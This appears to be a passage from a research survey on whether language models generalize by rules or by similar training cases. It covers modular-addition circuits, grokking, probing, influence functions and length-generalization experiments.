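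The filters for plurals, passives and the agreement of words like *this* and *these* with their nouns are narrower. Dai and colleagues explain that these filters remove the pattern only when it contains words from the test. The model still sees many passives with other verbs, so it could succeed by treating a new verb like a similar one.

Removing every example of a pattern from the corpus still leaves indirect evidence for it. For the five patterns common enough to compare, Dai and colleagues found that removing the 60,000 most influential sentences without the pattern did more harm than removing 60,000 sentences with it. Filtering out a pattern may therefore have little effect only because the most useful sentences stayed in the corpus. They also cite studies in which models failed to generalize to some constructions at all.

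### Rules for invented languages

Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, tested the claim that language models only reproduce surface patterns, such as which words tend to occur together. They described the rules of invented languages to models but gave no examples of correct output, so the prompt contained no similar case to copy. They used GPT-4o, OLMo-2, Llama-3, and Qwen3 with and without its "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. Each model answered 50 times per rule. The models date from 2024 or 2025, so their failures are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

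To check whether the models could have seen the tasks in training, the researchers searched eight large corpora for 19 strings from the prompts and answers. Only one string appeared, a handful of times and in unrelated texts. They also used the corpora to find the most likely next token after each of 12 versions of the translation prompts, and only one version led to part of a correct answer. These results make it unlikely that the models had memorized the answers, but they don't rule out training on similar puzzles, such as ciphers. The training data of GPT-4o and Qwen3 are not public.

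In one group of tasks, the models wrote stories. One prompt asked for an ordinary English story. Another listed rare letter pairs but still asked for ordinary English, and a third presented the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. These are the median shares of rare pairs, after the researchers had removed explanations and other extra text:

| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Story in the new language |
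|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 57% |
| Qwen3, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 63% |
| OLMo-2 | 0% | 0.6% | 71% |

Including the pairs in the prompt had only a small effect by itself, so the models were responding to the instructions for using the pairs. Llama-3, the only model without instruction tuning, hardly used the pairs in any condition. However, the task requires only a very simple rule, since joining pieces from a list is enough.

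Another task was to add an irrelevant verb next to each verb and mark it with *-qw*. When the prompt also asked for a verb with an unrelated meaning, the paired verbs were less similar in all five models. Zimmerman and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can act on relations between meanings, because verbs that occur together in ordinary text usually have related meanings.

Translation between two invented languages was harder, with about 15 conditions to satisfy at once. In the first language, *-qw* marked the past, *-jx* the present and *-kz* the future. In the second, *-jx* marked the past, *-kz* the present and *-qw* the future, so a model that copied the endings would get every tense wrong. All five models came closer to the correct answer than random strings did, but copying pieces of the prompt would also beat random strings. In a second version, the correct answer shared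 no characters with the prompt, so copying could not help. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Qwen3 with thinking reached a median of 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.06, while OLMo-2 and Llama-3 scored zero.

The best evidence of rule-based reasoning is that Qwen3 with thinking sometimes produced the exact answer. Chance or copied fragments could hardly satisfy so many conditions at once, so the model must have applied the rules, at least on those occasions. Unlike GPT-2 with addition, it didn't have to discover the rules from examples, because the prompt stated them. A model could therefore pass this test and still choose *pepulativeness* because it remembers *manipulativeness*.

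## Reading the method from the network's internals

The experiments so far infer a model's method from its answers, but circuit analysis looks for the method inside the network. A circuit is a set of parts, such as neurons and attention heads, that together produce some behaviour. Researchers propose what each part computes, then alter or delete parts and check whether the answers change as predicted. A circuit describes how a network computes a function, while the polynomial fitted to the parity networks described only which function they computed.

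### Adding numbers as angles

The best-understood circuit performs modular addition in a small transformer. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 pairs for addition modulo 113, representing each number as a single token. They worked out from the weights that the network places the numbers on circles and adds their angles.

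A clock works the same way. Each hour is 30°, so 10 o'clock is at 300°. Three more hours add 90°, which makes 390°, the same direction as 30°, or 1 o'clock. The network uses several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round k times, and the number n has the angle

$$\theta_k(n) = 360^\circ \times \frac{kn}{113}$$

For example, 70 + 57 is 14 modulo 113. On the circle with k = 14, after removing full turns, 70 is at 242.1° and 57 is at 22.3°. These angles add up to 264.4°, which is the angle of the number 14.

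The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine, so it needs a trigonometric identity to add two of them:

$$\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$$

For 70 and 57 this gives (−0.468 × 0.925) − (−0.884 × 0.379) = −0.097, the cosine of 264.4°. A similar identity gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the total, which is 1 for a perfect match.

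One circle isn't enough to pick out the answer reliably. On the circle with k = 14, the number 22 lies 3.2° from the correct answer, 14, and scores 0.998, while 14 scores 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, 14 scores 5 in total and 22 scores 1.4.

The main evidence for this account comes from interventions. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's outputs raised its loss (the measure of error that training reduces), while removing everything except those five lowered it by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, and accuracy did not change. When they blocked the ten directions that carry the sines and cosines from the neurons to the output, the network did worse than guessing.

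The method's unit rules are the positions of 113 numbers on five circles. A network that had them could answer all 12,769 sums.

### A lookup table and a rule in the same network

The network developed this method gradually. It fitted its training pairs within about 1,400 epochs but failed on the held-out pairs until around epoch 10,000, when test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the angle circuit had been growing for thousands of epochs before the jump. Test accuracy rose only when training removed the memorized answers, which happened because weight decay, a steady shrinking of the weights, favoured the more efficient circuit. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still gives this account of grokking. For much of its training, the network contained both a partial lookup table and a growing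 rule, so it was neither purely case-based nor purely rule-based.

Researchers can look for the rule in a half-trained network by filtering its outputs to keep only the part that depends on the sum of the two numbers, but this can overestimate how much of the rule the network contains. *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation-Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (2026) applied such a filter to a lookup table that stored the answers to 3,830 training pairs and scored all answers equally for the other 8,939. The filtered table answered all 8,939 correctly, because the filter averages over pairs with the same sum and so copies answers from stored pairs to unseen ones. A transformer's filtered accuracy of 95% early in training therefore doesn't show that it has learned to add.

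Kumar and Sankaranarayanan avoided this problem by filtering the scores for each pair separately. They kept eight frequencies, chosen from the training data alone. In ten runs with modulus 113, they measured accuracy on held-out pairs whose mirrors were also absent from training. The filtered scores reached 50% accuracy on these pairs a median of about 800 updates before the full scores did. Nothing could leak from one pair to another, so the network must already have been using the general method, hidden by memorized terms.

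### Perfect scores from different circuits

Some networks learn modular addition in other ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many small transformers on addition modulo 59. Some used the method above, which the paper calls the Clock. Others used the Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 5 lies in the direction of 3, and so does the midpoint between 2 and 4. The midpoint between 7 and 11 lies in the opposite direction, towards 9. All three pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and their midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore read the sum from the line. But 12 and 6 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre itself, which lies on every line. The Pizza's score for an answer contains a factor that reflects this:

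$$\left|\cos\frac{\theta_k(a)-\theta_k(b)}{2}\right|\ \cos\big(\theta_k(a)+\theta_k(b)-\theta_k(c)\big)$$

The first factor in the Pizza's score, which the Clock's score lacks, is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. Using several circles makes up for this weakness, since numbers opposite each other on one circle are not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network whose attention they had held constant, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%.

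The Clock and the Pizza are both general procedures, and a network can reach 100% accuracy with either. Many networks seem to use neither. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% on held-out pairs, only 34% arranged the numbers in circles. With two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The experiments varied the networks' width and attention, so these percentages don't describe any standard design. The researchers left the non-circular networks for later study. Even so, a perfect score on a random split isn't enough to show that a network adds angles.

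### Removing a square from the same task

Hu and colleagues trained five networks on addition modulo 59, using the settings of Zhong and colleagues except for the split. They removed a square of side 16 from the training data, covering the pairs in which both numbers were between 21 and 37, and found holes in all five networks. Test accuracy rose after the networks had fitted their training pairs, as in grokking, but stayed far below training accuracy. Hu and colleagues published maps without an accuracy figure for the square, so the size of the failure is hard to judge.

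Missing digit steps can't explain these holes, because each number is one token and the network receives no digits. The angle method needs only each number's place on the circles, and every number still appears in the training data with most of its partners. The training data also includes at least 42 of the 59 pairs that produce each answer from 0 to 58.

Closeness on the number line is not a good explanation either. The network starts with a random code for each number, so 29 is initially no more similar to 30 than to 5. Multiplying all the numbers by 7 modulo 59 also turns every correct sum into another correct one. For example, 29 + 30 = 0 becomes 26 + 33 = 0. Leaving out the pairs formed from 17 numbers spaced 7 apart should therefore make the task just as hard for the network as leaving out the pairs formed from 21 to 37. The square removes every such pair, so none of these 17 numbers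 ever occurs with another in training. This is a different kind of gap from the one in the GPT-2 experiments, where the model had already been trained on ordinary text containing numbers.

Theory partly explains why the number of missing combinations matters. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies learners whose training is unaffected by renaming the numbers. Early in training, large networks behave much like similarity-based kernel methods. The paper proves that, in this phase, such a learner can't generalize on modular addition unless it has seen at least a constant fraction of all possible pairs. Networks that leave this phase can generalize from a fraction that shrinks as the modulus grows. But the proofs assume a random sample of pairs, whereas the square causes trouble because its missing pairs are all together.

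### Executing a rule and learning it

Hu and colleagues conclude that even the ability to learn systematic algorithms depends heavily on seeing similar cases. This is compatible with Nanda and colleagues' finding that one finished network executes a rule, because Hu and colleagues show that training on a different set of pairs produces a different network, which gets some of the omitted pairs wrong. A network trained on a random split could add by angles for every pair, including 29 + 29, and still count as case-based by the removal test, because retraining without the square would have produced a different network.

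The circuit is the better guide to what a given model will do with new inputs, but the removal experiment is more useful for deciding what training data a future model needs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also mentions ungrokking, in which a network that has generalized goes back to memorizing when training continues on too little data. So a network that already executes a rule may still need enough examples to keep it.

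Hu and colleagues report no analysis of the five networks' internals, so the cause of their failure in the square is unknown. Even a network with a working angle circuit could have failed there if memorized terms outweighed the circuit's output on the missing pairs. Filtering each pair's scores separately, as Kumar and Sankaranarayanan did, could help identify such a network, because its accuracy in the square would rise. The averaging filter would not help, because it would fill in the missing pairs even for a lookup table.

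### Splits without mirror pairs

Like the square around (50, 50), this one removes the mirror of every pair in it. But missing mirrors can't fully explain why the same kind of network has holes here but scores 100% on a random split. In a random 80% split for modulus 59, about 150 of the roughly 700 test pairs have no mirror in training, and a network with 100% accuracy gets those right too.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan provide more direct evidence. With their mirror-free split for modulus 61, all ten networks ended with 98.9% to 99.7% accuracy on the held-out pairs. They took a median of 7,600 updates to reach 90% on pairs without a trained mirror, compared with 5,400 for networks with a random split and about as many different sums. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) excludes mirrors more simply, by using only the 6,328 pairs for modulus 113 in which the first number is larger. Small networks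 can therefore learn modular addition without mirrors if the missing pairs are scattered, so concentrating the missing pairs in one block is the likelier cause of the holes.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also prove a theorem about a non-random split. For a prime modulus p, they train on the pairs whose difference b − a is a nonzero square modulo p. These pairs make up just under half of the grid, and the held-out pairs form whole diagonal stripes. For every prime from 101 upwards, a wide enough network with one hidden layer can go from 0% to 100% on the held-out pairs while staying correct on the training pairs. The theorem doesn't rely on mirrors, since for some primes, such as 101, every held-out pair's mirror is held out too.

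The proof, however, starts from specially constructed weights that already include a core that does the arithmetic, along with units that spoil the answers to held-out pairs. These units fade during training. The theorem therefore shows that correct answers can emerge without training on the held-out pairs, but not that a network starting from random weights would learn the rule from this split. The stripes also leave most held-out pairs close to training pairs, unlike a solid square.

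### Heuristics and helices in pretrained models

Pretrained language models have to add ordinary numbers among many other things, and their circuits are less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) traced arithmetic in several of them to a fairly small set of neurons. Each neuron responds to a simple numerical pattern, such as one of the numbers lying in a certain range or the result having a certain form, and raises the probability of answers that fit the pattern. One neuron in layer 30, for example, most strongly promotes the tokens "5", "005" and "05", and the researchers classify it as responding to results from 4 to 6. No single neuron finds the answer, but their combined effect makes the correct answer the most probable. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorization.

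Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in similar models, including GPT-J, the model from the experiments with *-ity* and *-ness*. These models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The period-10 circle gives the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add with a version of the Clock, turning the helices for a and b into the helix for a + b. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different scales, since a neuron that responds to the period-10 circle would look like a last-digit heuristic when examined by itself.

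In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum. Another finds its last digit, which is 5 when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Together they give 95. When the model was asked how it got the answer, its output described the school method of carrying the one, so a model's account of its own method is poor evidence about its circuit.

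Whether many narrow heuristics count as cases or rules depends on how many the model needs and how widely each applies. The fact about 6 and 9, in that order, applies to 100 of the 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and 100 such facts cover every pair of last digits. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features active in quite different texts, including one where the model had to work out a journal's year of publication from its volume number. Facts that apply this widely are close to the rule for the units column in column addition. By contrast, only 18 of the 10,000 sums have a result from 4 to 6. A model that relied on such narrow patterns would need a great many of them, and even more for larger numbers.

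Under the unit-rule criterion, the pathways in Claude 3.5 Haiku count as a rule for short numbers. If the estimate is within four of the true sum, the estimate and the last digit together determine the answer. The method doesn't extend to arbitrarily long numbers, because estimating a 20-digit sum that closely is almost as hard as calculating it. A bag of heuristics is best placed between case-based and rule-based reasoning. Each heuristic is a small rule, but the collection becomes more case-like as its patterns get narrower.

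These three studies examined trained models and did not retrain them with selected sums left out, so they can't show which training examples the heuristics depend on. Removing a square around 50 + 50 from the training data would probably leave facts about last digits intact, since they occur everywhere on the grid, but it might prevent a model from learning a heuristic for two numbers near 50.

### A value can be present but unused

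Researchers often look for a method with a probe, a simple model trained to predict some quantity from a network's internal activity. If a probe can read the carry from a model that is adding, it is tempting to conclude that the model adds by columns. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested this kind of inference on a task with a known formula. Their transformers received a number N, a base B and a position D, and had to give the digit in that position when N is written in base B:

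$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, dividing 255 by 16 gives 15.9, which rounds down to 15, so the digit is 15.

They trained three ten-layer networks from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. They chose some numbers and some bases, and withheld every combination of the two from training. The networks averaged 99.83% on these combinations. They could not have memorized the tested pairs, but this test is easier than removing a square, because the training data usually included the next number up with the same base.

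The probe results are consistent with the networks following the formula step by step, but they do not establish it. At the token for the position D, a linear probe predicted $B^D$ almost perfectly and accounted for 96% of the variation in $N/B^D$. Probes given only the raw values of N, B and D did much worse, accounting for 25% and 50% of the variation in the two quantities. However, probes also did quite well on networks with random, untrained weights, in some cases nearly as well as after training. A quantity can therefore be easy to read simply because of the network's design and the way the inputs are written.

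To find out what the networks used, Darade and Thorat ran two prompts that differed in one input. While the network answered the first prompt, they replaced what the answer positions read from the D token with what those positions would have read in the second prompt. If that token passed on $N/B^D$, changing the number $N$ or the base $B$ in the second prompt should have changed the answer.

| Difference in the second prompt | Gave the first prompt's answer | Gave the second prompt's answer |
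|---|---|---|
| Number N | 100% | 0% |
| Base B | 100% | 0% |
| Position D | 0% | 99.84% |

Only the position mattered. The intermediate values were present at that token, but the route from it to the answer did not carry them. A wider search for the connections the networks needed found mostly separate routes for N, B and D that joined only at the answer positions. With just these connections, the networks still scored 93%.

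Darade and Thorat do not work out how the answer positions combine the three inputs, and the networks may still do structured arithmetic there. Their result therefore removes one reason to believe that the networks follow this particular sequence of steps, but it doesn't show that the networks are case-based. A probe for carries in an adding model would need the same kind of check. An experimenter could take the activity that encodes the carry in 47 + 48, insert it while the model works on 41 + 42, and see whether the answer changes from 83 to 93.

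## Estimating which pretraining documents an answer depends on

The direct way to test whether an answer depends on particular training examples is to retrain the model without them and see whether the answer changes. This is practical for GPT-2 and a few thousand sums, but pretraining a large language model is too expensive to repeat for each of, say, five million documents. Researchers therefore estimate how removing a document would change the answer.

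### The leave-one-out effect and its estimate

The quantity they want is the leave-one-out effect, the change in a model's output when one document is missing from its training data. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, approximate it from the trained model alone. Dai and colleagues, who used the method to find indirect evidence for grammar, give a formula that can be written as

$$f(w_{-i}) - f(w) \approx \frac{q^{\top} H^{-1} g_i}{N}$$

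Here w stands for the weights after training on all N documents, and w₋ᵢ for the weights after training without document i. The function f is the quantity the researcher wants to explain, such as the model's loss on the answer 99 to 42 + 57. The gradient gᵢ gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the loss on document i fastest, and q is the gradient of f. The Hessian, H, describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction.

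At the end of training, the gradients of the loss on all the documents sum to zero. Removing document i upsets this balance and pushes the weights in the direction gᵢ. Multiplying gᵢ by H⁻¹ makes the change in the weights larger in directions where the loss curves gently and smaller where it curves sharply, and multiplying the result by q gives the change in f. If f is the loss on an answer, a positive result means that removing the document raises that loss, so the document helped the model give the answer.

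In a model with one weight, the approximation can be close when there are many training examples. Suppose training sets the weight to the average of 1, 2, 3 and 10, which is 4. Leaving out the 10 would lower it to 2, a change of −2. If the loss is half the squared distance to each number, H is 1 and gᵢ is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula gives −6/4 = −1.5. With a thousand numbers, the error would fall from 25% to 0.1%.

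Language models need much rougher approximations, because the Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights has 49 quintillion entries. A common choice, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and approximates the curvature within each one.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the bottom of a bowl-shaped loss surface, which is rarely true of neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) reinterpreted the estimates for such networks. As *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) explains, they approximate the effect of raising or lowering the loss on a document while a penalty keeps the weights and outputs close to those of the trained model. Influence therefore measures how a trained model responds to a small adjustment, whereas the definition of case-based reasoning concerns a model retrained from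 scratch.

### Factual questions and calculations

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. Ranking all the pretraining data for a single question would have taken about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they sampled 5 million documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, from across the training run.

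Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 mathematical ones. The smaller model evaluated expressions like (7 − 4) × 7, the larger one solved equations like 5x + 21 = 91, and both calculated the slope of a line through two points. The models wrote out their working, and the researchers estimated each document's influence on the whole written answer.

Ruis and colleagues then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question. With the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. With the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. An answer counted as found even if its steps were in separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another. They conclude that the models' approach to these calculations is unlike retrieval.

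However, an answer can only rank highly if it is in the sample. A keyword search of part of the sample found a complete answer to only one of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the sample's contents may explain some of the gap. The search also found individual steps for 13 of those questions in documents outside the top 500, which is better evidence that the model did not depend on having seen those steps.

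A model can be case-based even if the answer wasn't in its training data. GPT-2 relied on neighbouring sums, and the equivalent here would be similar calculations with similar numbers. When Ruis and colleagues used another language model to describe the top documents, its descriptions often included such calculations for the slope and equation questions. For the arithmetic questions, the numbers in the documents were often much larger or smaller than those in the question.

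### Influence across questions of the same kind

The correlations between questions are more informative than the missing answers. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one question strongly predicted its influence on other questions of the same kind. Influence was mostly uncorrelated between factual questions and between different mathematical tasks. The strong correlations fit a rule-based learner, since a document that teaches the slope formula should help with any two points, whereas a case-based learner should draw on different documents when the numbers change.

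The correlation might also arise because the answers share a similar layout. As a control, Ruis and colleagues used questions that looked like the mathematical ones but had the answer in the prompt, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They still found that some of the correlation came from how the steps were formatted.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, show how strong that effect can be. They wrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false and multiple choice, and compared the gradients. Gradients from different benchmarks in the same format had an average similarity of about 0.4, where 1 is perfect alignment, while those from the same benchmark in two very different formats had a similarity near zero. They studied fine-tuning examples and used no curvature correction, so the result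 may not carry over to the pretraining documents that Ruis and colleagues studied.

The slope answers share both a procedure and a layout, while the control questions required no working. A better control would have the model solve the same slope problems in prose, in equations and in code. If the correlation came from the procedure, it should persist when the layout changes.

### Documents that demonstrate a procedure

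An explanation of how to calculate a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these explanations was a JavaScript function that divides y2 − y1 by x2 − x1. Ruis and colleagues call this procedural knowledge and conclude that the models combine it from many documents.

Documents that show how to carry out a procedure don't fit neatly under either case-based or rule-based reasoning. Suppose a model retrained without any documents that show how to find a slope could no longer find one. The original model's answers would have depended on particular examples, but a rule-based learner would also fail without them, as it would without the step 4 + 4 + 1, which was missing from GPT-2's training sums.

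A worked example can also both teach a method and serve as a case. A solution for the points (93, 28) and (74, 47) demonstrates the general method, but it is also a near neighbour of the problem with (93, 28) and (74, 48). An experimenter could separate these roles by comparing documents that demonstrate the same procedure, some with numbers close to the problem's and others with distant numbers. If removing the close ones harms the model's answer much more than removing equally many distant ones, the model is using the close ones as cases.

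Ruis and colleagues also found that individual documents usually had less influence on the mathematical answers than on the factual ones, relative to the information in the answer. They take this as a sign that the models generalize from a broader set of documents. A model that had learned a rule from many documents would produce this result, but so would a case-based model with many interchangeable neighbours.

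*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) shows that training models on abstract data before ordinary text speeds up later training and improves results on language, code and informal mathematics. "Procedural" has a different meaning here and refers to data whose content a few lines of code can summarize. The experiment does not show which documents a particular answer depends on.

### How well do the estimates predict retraining?

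Ruis and colleagues had the resources to check their method only on fine-tuning data. In one test, they removed 2,000 of 8,000 reading-comprehension examples and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model again on the remaining 6,000. Accuracy was 57% when they chose the removed examples at random, 43% when they used plain gradient similarity and 38% when they used influence. The method had evidently found examples that mattered, but the test gives little evidence that it would do so in pretraining data.

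Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, used a stricter test, the linear datamodeling score. The experimenter removes n different random subsets of the training data, retrains after each removal, and compares the resulting losses f with the predicted losses f̂:

$$\text{LDS} = \rho\left([\hat f(S_1), \dots, \hat f(S_n)],\ [f(S_1), \dots, f(S_n)]\right)$$

S₁ to Sₙ are the reduced training sets, and ρ is the rank correlation, which is 1 if the predictions put the removals in the right order and about zero if they are no better than guesses. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a model with about 2 billion weights, EK-FAC did no better than guessing. Their own method, which traces the effect of each example through every training step, scored 0.97. It became less accurate as they removed more data, and it takes three to five times as much compute per question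 as training the model.

EK-FAC's poor score doesn't contradict the reading-comprehension test. Random subsets differ little in total influence, so a method can identify the most important examples and still fail to rank random removals correctly. But *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) also reports that influence functions consistently perform poorly in most of its settings.

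Even the more exact method has trouble with a whole pretraining run. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The training data included problems that multiply and then add, while problems that add and then multiply were kept for the test. Influence scores for a full run of an 86-million-weight model reached an LDS of only 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.86 to 0.99 for stretches of 100 training steps in a larger model. The ranking of individual blocks of text barely correlated between runs with different random seeds or training settings, but the most influential kinds of text stayed much the same.

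This is a reason to trust the broad patterns in Ruis and colleagues' results more than the rank of any one document. It also complicates the claim that an answer depends on particular examples, since two models trained on the same data may depend on different ones.

Lee and colleagues then removed data for real. Starting from a checkpoint that solved 17 of the 200 test problems, they continued training without one kind of arithmetic text at a time:

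| Removed text | Example | Test problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Random blocks | – | 148 |
| Worked examples | Numbered steps in the test's own format | 0 |
| Single facts | 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
| Code | x = x * 2 | 139 |
| Explanations in words | "Multiply by 2 to get 34" | 144 |

The code and the explanations in words showed the same kind of two-step calculation as the worked examples but could not replace them, most likely because only the worked examples shared the test's layout. The model may therefore have needed only to see the format, so the zero doesn't show that it needed similar calculations.

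Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether influence functions find the sentences that teach a model a fact. They trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that named both parts of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, or just one part if that part was rare enough. Accuracy on facts that Wikipedia covered fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%, but more answers changed than this small drop suggests. The second model got 261 of the about 660 facts the first model knew wrong, and got about 160 others right, perhaps because some competing wrong answers had become less likely.

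For the facts that were lost, sentences naming both parts made up at most 26% of the ten most influential sentences. Many of the others named only one part, and these may also have helped. Still, the finding weakens the argument from missing answers, because a document can matter to an answer without appearing near the top of the ranking. Dai and colleagues also point out that if several documents teach the same thing, removing any one of them may change nothing, even though removing all of them would make the model fail.

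### Removing text that helped a model memorize

Retraining takes less compute if the experimenter repeats only a short part of the training. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, did this to find out why language models reproduce email addresses from their training data. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, on text containing addresses that each occurred once. The model did not output some of these addresses soon after training on them, but did after training on other text.

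The researchers found 177 such addresses. For each one, they went back to the checkpoint before the model first reproduced it, removed later text that overlapped with the names in the address, and repeated that stretch of training. The model no longer reproduced 167 of the 177 addresses. The addresses were still in the earlier training data, so the model had depended on similar text to reproduce them, such as addresses with the same first name.

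Some addresses would probably have disappeared after any change to the data. When Borkar and colleagues replaced the later text with fresh text, four addresses reappeared in only 35.7% of trials on average. By that rough standard, about 64% would have disappeared anyway, compared with 94% after the targeted removal. Removing addresses and retraining also caused the model to reproduce others it had not produced before. Dependence on cases is unsurprising here, since a model can't work out which addresses exist from a general rule, but the experiment measures that dependence directly instead of estimating it.

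### Proofs of open problems

A model that solves an open problem cannot have recalled the finished answer from its training data, because no answer existed. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991, as it describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It also published a version in the proof-checking language Lean, and the machine check establishes that the argument is correct. But a new proof can still combine known lemmas and techniques, and the model may have chosen them because they worked in similar problems. Testing for this reliance on similar cases would require retraining a model without the relevant earlier proofs while leaving enough mathematics for it to learn the methods.

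## Longer inputs and training on written-out rules

A simpler way to keep similar cases out of training is to test a model on problems longer than any it has trained on. Success on such problems is called length generalization. If all the training sums have at most five digits, a twelve-digit sum has no close neighbour among them, so a model that relies on neighbouring sums should fail. A model that adds column by column needs the same 200 facts at every length. By this reasoning, Hu and colleagues declined to call the fine-tuned Llama-2 rule-based, because its accuracy in base 9 fell as the numbers got longer.

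High accuracy on much longer sums is good evidence against reliance on neighbours, provided that the pretraining data didn't also include long sums. Failure is much harder to interpret. A model that adds column by column but makes occasional mistakes will fail on long enough sums. A model may also be able to add but match digits to the wrong columns, or it may have learned a rule that works only for short sums.

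### Every digit fact, but no three-digit sums

*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* separates some of these causes. It trained a very small one-layer transformer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which together contain all 200 column facts, then tested it on three-digit sums. The network got almost none right.

Layout caused part of the trouble. The training sums had a fixed width, as in 49+07=056. The network scored 92% on them but only 0.08% when the same sums had extra zeros, as in 049+007=0056. The numbers and the answer were the same, so a lack of similar cases can't explain the drop. The network had probably not learned to use the digits in their new positions. Accuracy on the padded sums stayed at practically zero with several other ways of encoding position. Adding padded sums to the training data raised it to 44% but lowered accuracy on the original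 format to 59%.

This network still scored zero on three-digit sums without a carry into the hundreds. In all its training data, the hundreds digit of the answer was 0 or 1, depending on whether the tens column produced a carry. The network seems to have learned to write that carry in the hundreds place, so for 241 + 320 it would write 0 there instead of 5. In a related network, the raw score for the carry digit exceeded the score for the correct digit by 99 to 288 points on average. Extra training examples aimed at this mistake made the correct digit score higher, but the same amount of extra data without such examples did not.

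After that repair, the network often got the top two digits of the answer right but the lower ones wrong. It improved most with examples that taught the lower digits together with the correct upper digits. Most of the remaining errors were in the tens digit alone, which tended to be too low without a carry into the hundreds and too high with one. These are the results for each stage, compared with a control:

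| Problem | Test sums | Control | With targeted examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Two-digit sums with extra zeros | 0.08% | 44.3% |
| Carry | Three-digit, no carry into the hundreds | 0% | 3.3% |
| Combining upper and lower digits | Three-digit, no carry into the hundreds | 31.0% | 54.1% |
| Tens digit | Three-digit, total of 1,000 or more | 66.4% | 82.2% |

The rows come from separate experiments with different starting points, and the last row's experiment used a larger, two-layer network. The carry repair looks weak because the table counts only completely correct answers. The top two digits were right in 69% of cases after the repair, compared with 0.1% in the control.

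The study also sorted the three-digit test sums by their carries. The examples that taught upper and lower digits together raised accuracy from 42% to 70% on sums with a carry into the hundreds, and from 39% to 59% on sums with a carry into the thousands. So the difficulty in combining digits also affected sums without carries. However, the later repairs presumably included three-digit sums, so the later scores would no longer measure generalization from two digits to three.

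The carry mistake is the most useful result for telling rules from cases. The rule "write the carry in the hundreds place" gives correct answers for two-digit sums, with or without extra zeros. It differs from column addition only when one of the numbers has a nonzero hundreds digit, which never happened in training. The network could therefore have failed on three-digit sums because it learned the wrong rule.

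### What a column-fact program can and can't do

On five splits of the two-digit sums, the study also scored its program for reassembling column facts, with and without the ability to swap the two digits in a fact:

| What the split withholds | Program | Program that can swap digits |
|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of sums | 100% | 100% |
| Some pairs of units digits | 0% | 85.0% |
| Some pairs of tens digits with a carry | 0% | 70.1% |
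| Chains of carries | 0% | 0% |
| One order of the two numbers | 9.1% | 100% |

These scores come from the program, not a trained transformer. The zeros for chains of carries are probably due to missing facts. If that split withholds every two-digit sum in which both columns carry, it also removes 55 of the 200 column facts, and swapping digits can't recover any of them. If a transformer failed on this split, the missing facts might be the only reason.

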